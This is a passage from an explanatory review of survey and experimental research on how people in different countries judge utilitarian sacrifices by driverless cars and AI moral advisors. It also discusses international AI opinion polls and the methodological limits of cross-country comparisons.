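Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all cars minimized deaths, but each buyer is tempted to choose a car that protects them and leave the sacrifice to others. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule. But people's median likelihood of buying a car was 21 if the government required it to minimize deaths and 59 if it didn't. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, a rule that puts people off buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents.

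The fifth survey compared cars with human drivers, so it bears on the extra machine penalty. Participants thought it was about equally moral for a human driver or a car's software to sacrifice the person in the car to save pedestrians, with a median rating of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law require the sacrifice from software than from a human driver, though average support was below the midpoint in both cases. People may find it easier to demand a sacrifice from software than to demand that a driver choose to die. These results again show no sign of an extra penalty for machines that make utilitarian choices, at least among Americans.

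### China and Japan

*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) asked 460 people in China about a car that could save five pedestrians by swerving, which would kill either its passenger or one other pedestrian. Participants said whether they would design a car to follow each of several strategies, and whether they would buy such a car.

| Strategy | Would design it (%) | Would buy it (%) |
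|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: sacrifice the few to save the many | 56 | 44 |
| Rawlsian: keep the highest risk of death as low as possible | 58 | 56 |
| Hybrid: protect the passenger, but otherwise save the many | 84 | 77 |

Support for the utilitarian car was about 12 points lower for buying than for designing, which resembles the American pattern. But more than half of the participants were also reluctant to buy a selfish car that always protected its owner, and participants rejected the two cars about equally often. Americans had clearly preferred the selfish car.

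The hybrid's popularity is puzzling, because it would also kill five pedestrians to protect its owner. It differs from the selfish car only in that it would save the larger group when its owner isn't at risk. Participants may have valued this feature, or they may have liked a description that sounded like a compromise. Everyone also saw the hybrid last, after three more extreme strategies.

Approval of the utilitarian car was 56% in China, compared with 76% in the first American survey. This gap is weak evidence of a national difference, although it is consistent with the trolley results. The surveys recruited people differently, and the American respondents judged which outcome was more moral in a scenario with ten pedestrians instead of five.

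*Causes of Social Dilemma*, a survey with 14,829 usable responses from across Japan, found the same conflict as in the United States between what people consider moral and what they would buy. Japanese people who usually rode with their families were unwilling to buy a car that minimized deaths, but having fellow passengers made no difference to their interest in a car that protected its occupants. About 17% of respondents chose the exact midpoint of the morality scale, and a forced choice would have recorded them as favouring one side.

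Researchers could also mistake weak interest in driverless cars in general for an objection to utilitarian ones. Morita and Managi (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, found that Japanese consumers would pay less for self-driving systems than earlier studies had estimated for Americans. A fair comparison between countries would therefore use the difference between people's interest in the two kinds of car, just as the extra machine penalty subtracts people's general attitude to AI.

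Some researchers have tried to get closer to real behavior by having people drive a virtual car. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), people's choices at the wheel mostly fitted utilitarianism. Sui cites this work among studies in which most participants leaned toward utilitarian choices even when that meant sacrificing themselves. Participants in a simulation are in no real danger, however, so this doesn't show that they would buy a car that might sacrifice them.

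### From driverless cars to AI advice

All of these studies measure which outcome people think a car should choose, or which car they would buy, not whether they want a machine to weigh lives at all. The Moral Machine had no option to refuse or to leave the decision to a human, so someone appalled by that idea could still have clicked on the picture with fewer deaths. In Bigman and Gray's earlier medical experiment, which let people leave the decision to a human, hardly anyone picked the computer alone.

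The Moral Machine had no human driver for comparison, so despite its enormous sample, it can't show whether people in any country judge a machine more harshly than a human driver for the same choice.

A car in a crash is also a poor model for an AI moral advisor because it has no time to ask questions. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die, but the food bank volunteer would have to guess how badly thirty households needed food and how much the hospital visit meant. People might accept a fixed rule for an emergency but want an advisor to be more flexible.

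The social dilemma may apply better to AI advice. People might approve of assistants that encourage everyone to give strangers' interests equal weight, but prefer an assistant that favors their own interests. A survey that asked only what advice an AI should give would then overestimate how much people want impartial advice for themselves. Researchers could test this in several countries by asking participants which assistant other people should have and which they would use themselves.

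### How a German commission handled the issue

In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving proposed ethical rules for driverless cars. Awad and colleagues described them the following year as the only official guidelines so far on how such cars should handle these dilemmas. Three parts of the rules bear directly on the survey results:

- Protecting human life takes priority over protecting animals.
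- Cars must not distinguish between victims by personal features such as age.
- The rules neither require nor rule out programming a car to sacrifice a few people to save many.

The first rule matches public opinion almost everywhere. Support for the second depends on how researchers ask the question. The second rule conflicts with the Moral Machine results, in which visitors strongly favoured the young, but it matches what most of Bigman and Gray's American and British participants wanted when equal treatment was an option. Awad and colleagues warned that a government with such a rule would have to explain it, and would face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed children.

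The third leaves open whether cars should minimize deaths, the choice on which survey results are most consistent. A government that allowed this would probably have public support for the principle, but the American surveys suggest that fewer people might buy the cars if the government required it.

The guidelines also say that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. Awad and colleagues doubt that this rule would suit every country, because people in places with weaker institutions distinguish less between pedestrians who obey the law and those who don't.

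The commission's rules show that a government can limit what a machine may consider without deciding every trade-off in advance, though they were proposals and may not match current German law. A car can follow the rule on personal features by not detecting anyone's age or gender, as Bigman and Gray suggest. That would be harder for an assistant, because users often mention such details, and good advice about an elderly man's hospital visit may depend on them.

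## What do international opinion polls on AI add?

Opinion polls cover more countries than the experiments on AI advice, and many use representative samples, unlike the Moral Machine. But none of the major polls includes a question about utilitarian advice, meaning advice to harm one person for the greater benefit of others. They mostly measure optimism (the expectation that AI will do more good than harm), trust (the belief that an AI is reliable or acts in one's interests) and willingness to delegate (being prepared to give an AI a role or a decision). These attitudes are easy to confuse, but people in one country can score high on one and low on another, and none of the three is the same as wanting utilitarian advice.

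### Can AI make ethical decisions?

VCIOM, Russia's state-owned polling centre, has asked one of the most direct questions: whether AI can make decisions in line with ethical and moral norms. Its *Этика искусственного интеллекта* ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"), published in July 2026, reports that only 6% of Russians think today's AI can do this, and a third think it never will.

The question was about an AI making decisions, so this result doesn't show that people reject moral advice from AI. On matters of human life and health, 82% saw AI only as a support tool that can offer options while a person makes the final decision, according to a news report on the poll (Kozlova, 2026, *ВЦИОМ*). In Bigman and Gray's medical experiment, most people similarly chose a doctor advised by a computer.

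Most Russians accepted AI offering options, but they might not accept it recommending one. For example, they might object if an assistant told the food bank volunteer to break her promise, rather than listing that as an option alongside keeping it or looking for another van. The poll also can't show whether Russians would object more to utilitarian or to rule-based advice. Someone who doubts that AI can be ethical might think it too calculating, or too rigid to know when a rule should give way.

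### Letting AI be a doctor, teacher or companion

The 35-country study uses data from an online survey that a Saudi cultural centre ran in July and August 2023. The survey covered roles for AI rather than ethics. Participants said whether they agreed with four statements about using AI, with no neutral option. The table shows the percentage who agreed somewhat or strongly, as Yankouskaya and colleagues report it.

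| Role for the AI | What participants would use it for | Average | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Support with day-to-day tasks | 76 | 51 | 89 |
| Mental health advisor | Talking through a minor problem | 61 | 33 | 86 |
| Teacher | Teaching their own child | 50 | 25 | 77 |
| Doctor | Diagnosing them | 45 | 26 | 71 |

The mental health question comes closest to moral advice, because the AI talks with someone about a personal problem and leaves any decision to them. It also had the widest range, 53 points. The "companion" question is less about friendship than its label suggests, and many people who agreed may have been thinking of something like a calendar assistant.

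Some of the difference between countries reflects differences in the people surveyed, such as how much they trust information they find online. Yankouskaya and colleagues controlled for that trust, as well as gender, optimism about one's own future, life satisfaction, anxiety and loneliness. The highest and lowest countries were still nearly 30 points apart. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were towards the top, and France, Sweden and the UK were towards the bottom.

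Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may accept an AI doctor or teacher because human ones are scarce, and they may prefer to discuss mental health with a machine where the subject carries a stigma. Some governments also present AI as a route to national progress. The study didn't test these explanations, but the first two would matter for moral advice. Someone who is ashamed to ask a relative about leaving a marriage might ask a chatbot, whatever kind of advice they want. High willingness to use an AI advisor could then reflect a shortage of other people to ask.

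People's individual characteristics mattered nearly as much as their country. For the doctor role, the model predicted that 54.5% of people with fairly high trust in online information would agree, compared with 30.4% of those with fairly low trust. It also predicted that 49% of men and 35% of women would agree.

Online surveys often overrepresent urban, educated and digitally skilled people. This may have raised the percentages, perhaps more in countries where fewer people are online. The survey is also more than three years old, and many respondents had probably never used a chatbot for advice.

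### Which jobs people fear giving to AI

*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, with samples representative by age and gender. Respondents rated how afraid they were of AI working as a judge, doctor, care worker, manager, religious worker or journalist, from 0 (not at all afraid) to 100 (extremely afraid).

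AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, while AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17. As with the trolley cases, people in different countries largely agreed on which uses were worse but differed in how strongly they felt. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China.

India and Saudi Arabia were therefore among the most fearful countries in this study but among the most willing to give AI a role in the other study. People may fear AI doctors in general and still use one if the alternative is no doctor. People in some countries may also give higher ratings on any question, which the next section examines. A developer who saw only one of these surveys could badly misjudge how Indian users feel about AI.

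Dong and colleagues proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the traits the job needs. Participants rated how much each job required eight traits, including warmth, fairness and competence, and how much AI could ever have them. From these ratings, the researchers counted how many of the eight requirements AI could meet. This count explained about 40% of the variation in average fear across countries and jobs, but only 0.4% of the variation among individual answers, so it is almost useless for predicting what a particular person thinks.

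The model also consistently underestimated people's fear of AI judges. Something besides missing traits must worry them, perhaps the power a judge has over others. An AI moral advisor has no such power, so this fear may not carry over to it.

A religious worker might seem closer to a moral advisor. After accounting for the eight traits, Dong and colleagues found no reliable difference between fear of AI religious workers and fear of AI journalists. But they described a religious worker as someone trained to perform rituals and religious duties, so participants may not have been thinking about moral guidance.

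Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between fear of AI in any of the six jobs and any of the cultural and economic measures they checked, including individualism, religiosity, national income and relational mobility. With 20 countries, a correlation must be about 0.44 or stronger to reach significance, so they could have missed weaker links. But in the trolley study, the correlations between relational mobility and willingness to sacrifice were well above that level. If national attitudes to AI and to sacrifice had the same cultural source, we would expect relational mobility to predict both.

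### Trusting chatbots more than politicians

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, regularly surveys people around the world about AI in a series called Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* combines seven rounds of the survey, covering more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and reports that 58% of respondents trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

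That sounds like a strong wish to delegate. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* supports the same claim with a question about whether AI could make better decisions for people than their government representatives. But many people have a low opinion of politicians, and someone can think a chatbot would do better without wanting it to govern. The comparison with faith and community leaders is more relevant because people often ask these leaders for moral advice. Trust in chatbots was about 12 points higher than trust in them.

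However, participants rated whether chatbots and leaders act in the participants' own best interests, and advice based on impartial beneficence often goes against the user's interests. If an assistant told Janet, the engineer in the earlier dilemma, to leave her mother and rebuild houses, she might trust it less to act in her best interests. High trust in chatbots could therefore mean that people see them as loyal, which is close to the opposite of wanting them to be impartial.

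People were also more likely to trust chatbots (55%) than AI companies (about 34%). Users might accept a default stance they saw as the chatbot's own but object to the same stance if they saw it as the company's choice.

The participants behind these percentages were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. Two thirds of them used AI for emotional support at least monthly, and 15% did so daily.

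### Why one round can't rank countries

Each round of Global Dialogues has about 1,000 participants. If 1,050 people were spread evenly over 70 countries, each country would have 15, and a national figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 25 points. The margin for the difference between two countries would be about 36 points.

With 15 participants per country, a ranking would show large gaps even if every country were the same. If exactly 55% of people in all 70 countries trusted chatbots, chance alone would typically put the lowest country at about 25% and the highest at about 85%. A newspaper could report a 60-point gap between the most and least trusting nations, but another round of the survey would produce a different order.

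If every round asked the question, combining all seven would give about 86 people per country and a margin of error of about 11 points. But a sample meant to represent the world would probably include many people from India and China and very few from small countries. Global Dialogues can still estimate an average across all participants, because that estimate uses the whole sample.

### Driverless cars and robot surgery in 29 countries

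The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is much better suited to comparing countries. Research institutes in each country ask the same questions, and the data on AI cover about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, an average of more than 1,400 per country. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed three of the questions for NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

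On average, 57% of adults were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with having a robot operate on them. About 60% worried that machines and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than average with both driverless cars and robot surgery. People in the Philippines were the most concerned on all three questions. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars, but close to average on surgery.

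The result for the Philippines is unlikely to be a fluke of one survey. In an older world poll, reported in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe*, 88% of people there said they wouldn't feel safe in a car without a human driver, the highest figure of any country.

People can be comfortable in a driverless car without approving of how it would handle a moral trade-off. Most passengers presumably think about whether the car will crash, not whom it would sacrifice. Japan is one of the countries most at ease with driverless cars, but in the Japanese survey described earlier, people who usually rode with their families were unwilling to buy a car that minimized deaths.

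Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in answers to the three ISSP questions. The rest was among people in the same country. Fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some of the differences between countries may be due to when people were surveyed.

### How a wide gap can go with a small share

A between-country share of 5% to 7% is consistent with the gap of nearly 30 points in the 35-country study. The gap compares only the two most extreme countries, while the share also takes into account disagreement within every country.

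Imagine a world divided into two equal blocs. In one bloc, 35% of people in every country are willing to use an AI advisor, and in the other, 65% are. The overall average is 50%, and every country is 15 points away from it. The variance between countries is 0.15², or 0.0225. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer with an average of 50% is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The between-country share is therefore:

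0.0225 / 0.25 = 9%

So even if countries were split into two groups 30 points apart, the share would be only 9%. Countries rarely divide so neatly, and if national figures were spread evenly from 35% to 65%, the share would fall to 3%.

Real figures from the ISSP question about jobs show the same thing. About 43% of people were worried in Finland and 82% in the Philippines, a gap of 39 points. If the other countries were spread evenly between them, differences between countries would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. Bautista and colleagues used a statistical model that measures variation on a different scale, so their figure needn't match this one exactly, but the two are close.

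In the 35-country study by Yankouskaya and colleagues, we estimate that differences between countries make up about 8% of the variation left after accounting for the measured characteristics. Countries and individuals together account for 52% of that variation. The other 48% has a fixed size of about 3.29 in this kind of model, so the total is 3.29 / 0.48, or about 6.85, of which the variance between countries is 0.541. The between-country share is therefore only slightly above the ISSP's, even though this is the study with the 30-point gap.

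Differences between countries seem to explain an even smaller share of the variation in fear of AI in different jobs. Dong and colleagues created artificial "countries" by drawing 500 answers at random from the whole sample. These groups' averages had a variance of roughly 2, which implies a variance of about 1,000 among individuals (2 × 500). The averages of real countries had a variance of 13 to 37, depending on the job. That is far more than chance would produce, but only about 1% to 4% of all the variation.

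Opinions overlap widely even between Finland and the Philippines, which are at opposite ends of the ISSP ranking. A randomly chosen person from Finland and one from the Philippines have a 46% chance of agreeing on whether they are worried about jobs, compared with 51% for two people from Finland. An assistant that adapted to a user's country would be right about the user's opinion more often than one that ignored it, but in a country like Finland it would still be wrong about nearly half of its users.

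### What general optimism leaves out

Polls on general attitudes to AI get the most attention, but their questions are the least related to moral advice. Two such polls, each covering 37 countries, appeared within a week of each other in September 2026 with conflicting headlines. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reported pessimism about jobs and inequality. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), from Gallup, reported that optimism outweighs concern, although worry is high in Western countries.

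Both can be right, because people can expect AI to destroy jobs and still think it will do good overall. According to APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the Pew survey, 76% of people in South Korea expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, the joint highest figure, and 54% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor. Yet South Korea was one of the few countries where more people were excited than concerned about AI in daily life.

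Even in South Korea, only 21% of people were more excited than concerned about AI. A smaller share were more concerned than excited, so well over half must have been equally excited and concerned, or had no opinion. In Bangladesh, which was also among the more excited countries, only 10% were more excited than concerned.

Optimism about AI is also a poor predictor of willingness to delegate decisions to it. In June 2026, VCIOM asked Russian internet users questions from a Pew survey of Americans. VCIOM's *ИИ, который тревожит (американцев) и воодушевляет (россиян)* ("AI that worries Americans and excites Russians") compares the answers.

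| Percentage of internet users | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Excited about the spread of AI | 21 | 10 |
| See high benefits for society | 41 | 25 |
| See high risks for society | 52 | 57 |
| Reject AI in governing the country | 59 | 60 |

Russians were twice as likely to be excited about AI, but the two groups were almost equally opposed to it having a role in government. A developer who saw only the excitement figures might expect Russians to be much more willing to let AI make political decisions.

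Other countries' rankings also depend on the question. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual report on AI, compares how far people in more than 30 countries agreed with eight general statements about AI. Agreement and optimism were very high in Indonesia and China, while Japan had some of the lowest agreement. Yet in the ISSP, the Japanese were among the most comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery. In the older world poll, 86% of Indonesians said they wouldn't feel safe in a driverless car, though their attitudes may have changed since.

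In another comparison in the Stanford chapter, India and Nigeria ranked highest for both trust in AI and deliberate use of it at work. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG also covered trust in AI and its use in general. Someone who trusts AI to draft a report may not want its opinion on whether to break a promise.

Using optimism about AI to predict who wants utilitarian advice could even mislead a developer. China is among the most optimistic countries about AI, while 52% of Americans in the Pew survey were more concerned than excited. Yet in the trolley studies, Chinese participants were much less willing than Americans to sacrifice one person to save several.

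With a single question, an international poll could measure the attitude that existing polls miss. Each participant would read one short piece of advice, either utilitarian or rule-based and from either a human or an AI, and say whether they would trust the advisor. The answers would show how much more trust an AI loses than a human does by giving utilitarian rather than rule-based advice. With a sample the size of the ISSP's, about 360 people in each country would see each of the four versions. The estimate for a typical country would then have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large difference but not to rank countries with similar ones.

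## How much of a measured country difference is real?

Recruiting more people in each country reduces chance differences, but it doesn't correct for differences in how people use a rating scale, which language they read, or how researchers found them. These problems can change how countries rank in an opinion poll. They are less of a threat to the best-supported findings about sacrifice, such as the gap between China and the West.

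### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with any statement they read, some prefer the ends of a scale, and others stay near the middle. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) summarises a 26-country study that found major national differences in these habits. People in countries that were more collectivist or more accepting of unequal power agreed more and gave more answers at the positive end of the scale. Research Live's *Lost in translation?* reports a survey of 20,000 people in ten countries, in which Brazilians and Mexicans chose the ends of scales most often, followed by people in India, Russia and China. Japanese respondents avoided the ends and chose the midpoint more often.

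Such habits could explain some odd results in the AI polls. A tendency to give high ratings would make people in India look both unusually afraid of AI and unusually willing to give it a role. Japan's low agreement with general statements about AI may partly reflect a preference for the midpoint of the scale.

These habits also make cultural explanations harder to test. If people in collectivist countries are more likely to agree with any survey statement, collectivism will correlate with agreement that AI is good, even if collectivism has no effect on what people think of AI.

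Researchers can estimate how much differences in the use of rating scales distort country comparisons by having everyone rate the same fictional people. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* did this with 30 short character descriptions. Because everyone read the same descriptions, national differences in the ratings mostly showed how people used the scale. Correcting for these differences changed how countries ranked on self-reported conscientiousness.

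Answering habits can't easily explain the gaps in the 42-country trolley study, because participants chose between two pictures instead of using a scale.

The extra machine penalty is also partly protected from differences in how people use the rating scale. In the invented country A from the first section, the four average ratings were 5.0, 4.5, 4.5 and 3.5, and the penalty was 0.5. If people elsewhere felt the same but rated everything half a point higher, the penalty would still be 0.5, because the half point cancels out. If they instead used more of the scale, so that each average was 1.4 times as far from the midpoint of 4, the ratings would be 5.4, 4.7, 4.7 and 3.3, and the penalty would be 0.7 even though they felt the same. Researchers can remove this false difference by dividing each country's penalty by the standard deviation of its ratings, which also increases when people use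 more of the scale.

### Translation

An accurate translation can still measure something different from the original. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that people who say they trust an AI may mean that it performs well, that it is sincere, or that they would rely on it when unsure. The nearest word in another language may favour one of these meanings.

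In the drone study, OECD participants rated the AI 0.52 points above the human on capability but 0.63 points below on moral trust. If one translation suggested capability and another suggested sincerity, two identical populations could appear to differ by more than a point. That is a worst case, but it is larger than the gap the study found between India and the OECD on either measure.

A dilemma written for people in one country can also confuse people in another. In the 45-country study by Bago and colleagues, 19% of participants in the Eastern cluster found the dilemmas confusing, compared with 9% in the Western cluster. The researchers note that the speedboat dilemma was written for Americans and that people elsewhere may have struggled to follow some versions. Confused people give more random answers, which can make a population look less sensitive to a moral distinction than it is.

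### Judging in a second language

People sometimes accept more sacrifices when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) reported a substantial effect and argued that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to causing harm.

Later research found a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found an overall effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 in personal dilemmas like the footbridge case, but there was no reliable effect in impersonal dilemmas like the switch case or in stories about everyday morality. Another meta-analysis, described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, also found an effect only in personal dilemmas, and it was very small. *Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio,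 Crespi and colleagues, 2022) also found a reliable effect, but couldn't establish that it depended on the type of dilemma.

How well people know the language of a question may affect their answer. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, concludes that proficiency affects answers to personal dilemmas but rarely to impersonal ones. In *Meanness trumps language*, Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023) found no effect of language among 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish from an early age.

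This matters for one of the most striking results in the 42-country study, because Awad and colleagues didn't offer the trolley problems in Vietnamese. Most participants in Vietnam probably read the footbridge case in a foreign language or relied on the pictures, while those in China and Germany could use their own language.

A language effect of 0.32 standard deviations would raise acceptance of sacrifice from about 53% to 66%, the figure measured in Vietnam. Without that effect, Vietnam would be close to Germany's 49% but still well above China's 32%. If the effect were below 0.2, the usual benchmark for a small one, Vietnam's figure without it would be at least 58%. Language could therefore explain most of the gap between Vietnam and Germany, but probably less than half of the gap between Vietnam and China. Language can't explain why Chinese participants accepted less sacrifice than Germans.

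### Who takes part

Website volunteers often give different answers from a random sample of the same country. In China, acceptance was ten points higher among volunteers than in the random sample for the footbridge, and six points higher for the switch. The two studies were several years apart, which may explain part of the difference, but a researcher who compared volunteers in one country with a random sample in another could easily misstate the gap between the countries by ten points. The gap between China and Western countries was similar in both studies because each study used the same kind of sample for China as for the Western countries.

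Age may account for part of the difference between volunteers and random samples. Awad and colleagues cite research showing that people have become more accepting of sacrifice in footbridge-type dilemmas over recent decades, with acceptance reaching 45% to 60% among those born after 1990. So a country whose volunteers are unusually young will tend to look more utilitarian than it is. The website's visitors also leaned left politically and weren't very religious. Because the researchers identified countries by internet address, a British tourist in Hanoi would have counted as a participant from Vietnam.

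A probability sample, in which researchers select people at random from the population, avoids most of these problems. Online panels usually match the population on a few characteristics such as age and gender, but a panel member in a poor rural area may have little in common with neighbours who have never been online.

Poorer countries, where this matters most, have the fewest other surveys to check results against. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on public attitudes that drew on a database of 218 studies, describes the Global South as starkly underrepresented. It also warns that results depend heavily on a survey's wording, sampling and timing.

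### Who remains after exclusions

Researchers often drop participants who fail attention checks or already know the trolley problem. Bago and colleagues collected data from 27,502 people and dropped 80.6% of them from the main analysis. The most common reason was familiarity with moral dilemmas, which ruled out 57% of participants in the Western cluster and 43% in the Eastern one.

Familiarity with the trolley problem is unlikely, on its own, to create a large difference between countries in how many people accept a sacrifice. Suppose that in every country, 80% of people who know the problem accept a sacrifice, as do 60% of people who don't. If nobody were excluded, the acceptance rate would be less than three percentage points higher in the Western cluster than in the Eastern one, with no difference in attitudes between them.

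The exclusions may matter more because they remove different kinds of people. Bago and colleagues suggest that people who learned about the trolley problem at college are more educated, while attention checks may remove people who find long texts difficult. The remaining participants could then be unusual in different ways in each country.

They therefore repeated their analysis with everyone included. Personal force and using a death as a means still had separate effects. But in the trolley dilemma, only the full sample gave strong evidence that these two factors reinforce each other in the Eastern cluster, and moderate evidence that this interaction was related to collectivism.

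The smaller samples may have hidden these patterns. Bago and colleagues planned for 1,800 people per cluster in this part of the study, but exclusions left only 323 in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern one. They hadn't planned the full-sample analysis in advance, so its results are tentative. Still, strict exclusions can either hide or create a cultural difference.

### Correlations across a few dozen countries

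A study with 70,000 participants has only 23 data points if it compares the averages of 23 countries. With so few points, a correlation must reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, researchers would detect it less than a third of the time, and any significant estimate would be too high by at least a third.

The countries also aren't independent. Australia, Canada and New Zealand share a language and much of their history, so finding the same pattern in all three is closer to one observation than three. If the 23 countries carried only as much information as eight independent ones, a correlation would need to reach 0.71 to be significant. The correlation between relational mobility and flipping the switch is 0.67, so it would narrowly miss significance.

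Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations. They created pairs of variables with no causal link but made neighbouring nations resemble each other. A standard analysis should wrongly find a link about 5% of the time, but it did so up to 77% of the time when neighbours were very similar. When the similarity came from related languages instead, the figure was 36%.

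A reanalysis of 12 published correlations accounted for distance and language. Six of them became compatible with no link, including two of the six correlations that concerned cultural values and four of the six that did not.

In the 42-country trolley study, the controls for culture and income don't fully capture what neighbouring countries share. The correlation with relational mobility was even stronger among Asian countries alone, but this does little to solve the problem. Claessens and colleagues warn against relying on separate analyses of each region, because countries within a region are still related.

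*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) argues that controlling for these connections by default can remove bias, but can also do nothing, make estimates less precise or introduce new bias. For example, if relational mobility affects moral judgment and neighbouring countries have similar levels of it, removing everything that neighbours share would discard much of the evidence. *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, a reply from the team that ran the simulations, argues that the poor performance of the usual controls is concerning whether or not the team's own alternative works better. Both papers give reasons to treat the relational mobility explanation as a hypothesis.

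Even a sound correlation between countries may not hold between people. Imagine two countries in which people either can or can't easily replace their friends:

| Invented figures | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Share who can easily replace friends | 20% | 80% |
| Of these, share who accept the sacrifice | 45% | 75% |
| Of everyone else, share who accept it | 55% | 85% |
| **Share of the whole country who accept it** | **53%** | **77%** |

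People in the country with more relational mobility accept more sacrifice on average, but within each country, people who can easily replace their friends accept less. An AI assistant that applied the pattern in national averages to individuals would predict the wrong direction in both countries.

### Do people do what they say they would?

Nearly all the evidence on sacrifice comes from imaginary deaths. *Of mice, men, and trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared imaginary choices with one that participants thought was real. Participants could let five mice receive a painful electric shock, or press a button to shock one other mouse instead. The shocks were fake. About 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of people who only imagined the situation.

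Participants' answers to a set of trolley-style dilemmas didn't predict whether they pressed the button, but they did predict some of their thoughts and feelings about the decision. This is a serious problem for using trolley answers to predict behavior. But a single choice about mice is a crude measure of how someone acts, and people may treat mice differently from humans. In a reply, Plunkett and Greene (2019) argued that the researchers had overlooked evidence and misunderstood what trolley dilemmas are best for, which is revealing how people think.

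Trolley answers seem to reflect a broader attitude. Bago and colleagues found that they correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with agreement with general statements about instrumental harm, but only at 0.05 to 0.20 with agreement with statements about impartial beneficence. Trolley answers are therefore weak evidence of whether people want advice that treats strangers and family equally.

Imaginary choices can still be used to compare countries if they differ from real ones by the same amount everywhere. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) tested this with British and Chinese participants, using a laboratory version of the trolley problem with real economic consequences. The Chinese participants were still less willing to sacrifice one person for five. In a second experiment, the gap between the two groups was wider when the harm was less severe than death, whereas Jiang and Harvey found no detectable effect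 of severity. The difference between Britain and China therefore isn't just a reaction to an absurd story, but we can't say the same for most other pairs of countries.

Some country differences change when money is involved. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* describes earlier research in which people in countries with high relational mobility gave social support more often and trusted strangers more. But they didn't contribute more in cooperation experiments with real payments.

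Reported trust in AI is an imperfect predictor of behavior too. Everett and colleagues describe people who follow advice from an AI they distrust and people who say they trust an AI but don't use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study, apparently the 12-country one, in which AI advice changed people's judgments about as much as human advice did.

### Which studies could detect a difference in the extra machine penalty?

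Among the main datasets, only the 12-country study appears to have tested both kinds of advice from both human and AI advisors in more than one country. Its 12 countries make 66 pairs, so even if the penalty were the same in every country, about three pairs would look significantly different by chance. A single test of whether the penalty varies across all 12 countries would be more informative than a ranking.

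| Dataset | Kind of sample | What it measured | Compared humans and AI? | Can it detect a country difference in the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, 42 countries | Website volunteers | Judgment | No | No |
| Bago and colleagues, 45 countries | Mostly young, educated internet users | Judgment | No | No |
| Ahlenius and Tännsjö, 3 countries | Random samples | Judgment | No | No |
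| Pandemic leaders, 22 countries | Online, roughly representative by age and gender | Trust | Humans only | No |
| Moral Machine, 130 countries | Website volunteers | Judgment | Machines only | No |
| Myers and Everett, UK | Online panel | Judgment, trust and willingness to rely | Yes | No, one country |
| Wolff, Germany | Mostly students | Change of mind | Yes | No, one country |
| *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, 12 countries | Not described in the summary | Trust and change of mind | Yes | Yes, if the difference is large |
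| Agrawal and colleagues, India and OECD | Online recruits | Trust and reliance | Yes | No, the advice broke no moral rule |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US | Participants in two countries | Blame | Yes | Only for blaming robots that decide |
| Yankouskaya and colleagues, 35 countries | Online survey | Willingness to delegate | AI only | No |
| Dong and colleagues, 20 countries | Representative by age and gender | Fear | AI only | No |
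| Global Dialogues, 70 countries | About 1,000 people per round | Trust | Yes, but without advice | No |
| International Social Survey Programme, 29 countries | National samples of adults | Comfort and worry | Machines only | No |

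## How do today's assistants handle moral trade-offs across languages and countries?

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote or chose the advice, so the results don't show what assistants recommend by default. Tests from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence of these defaults. Recent models' answers treat diverting a trolley to save five people as acceptable but differ on harsher sacrifices, much as people's answers do. The models' answers also change with the wording and language of the question, but asking in a particular language doesn't reliably bring them closer to its speakers' views.

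### Do models give utilitarian answers?

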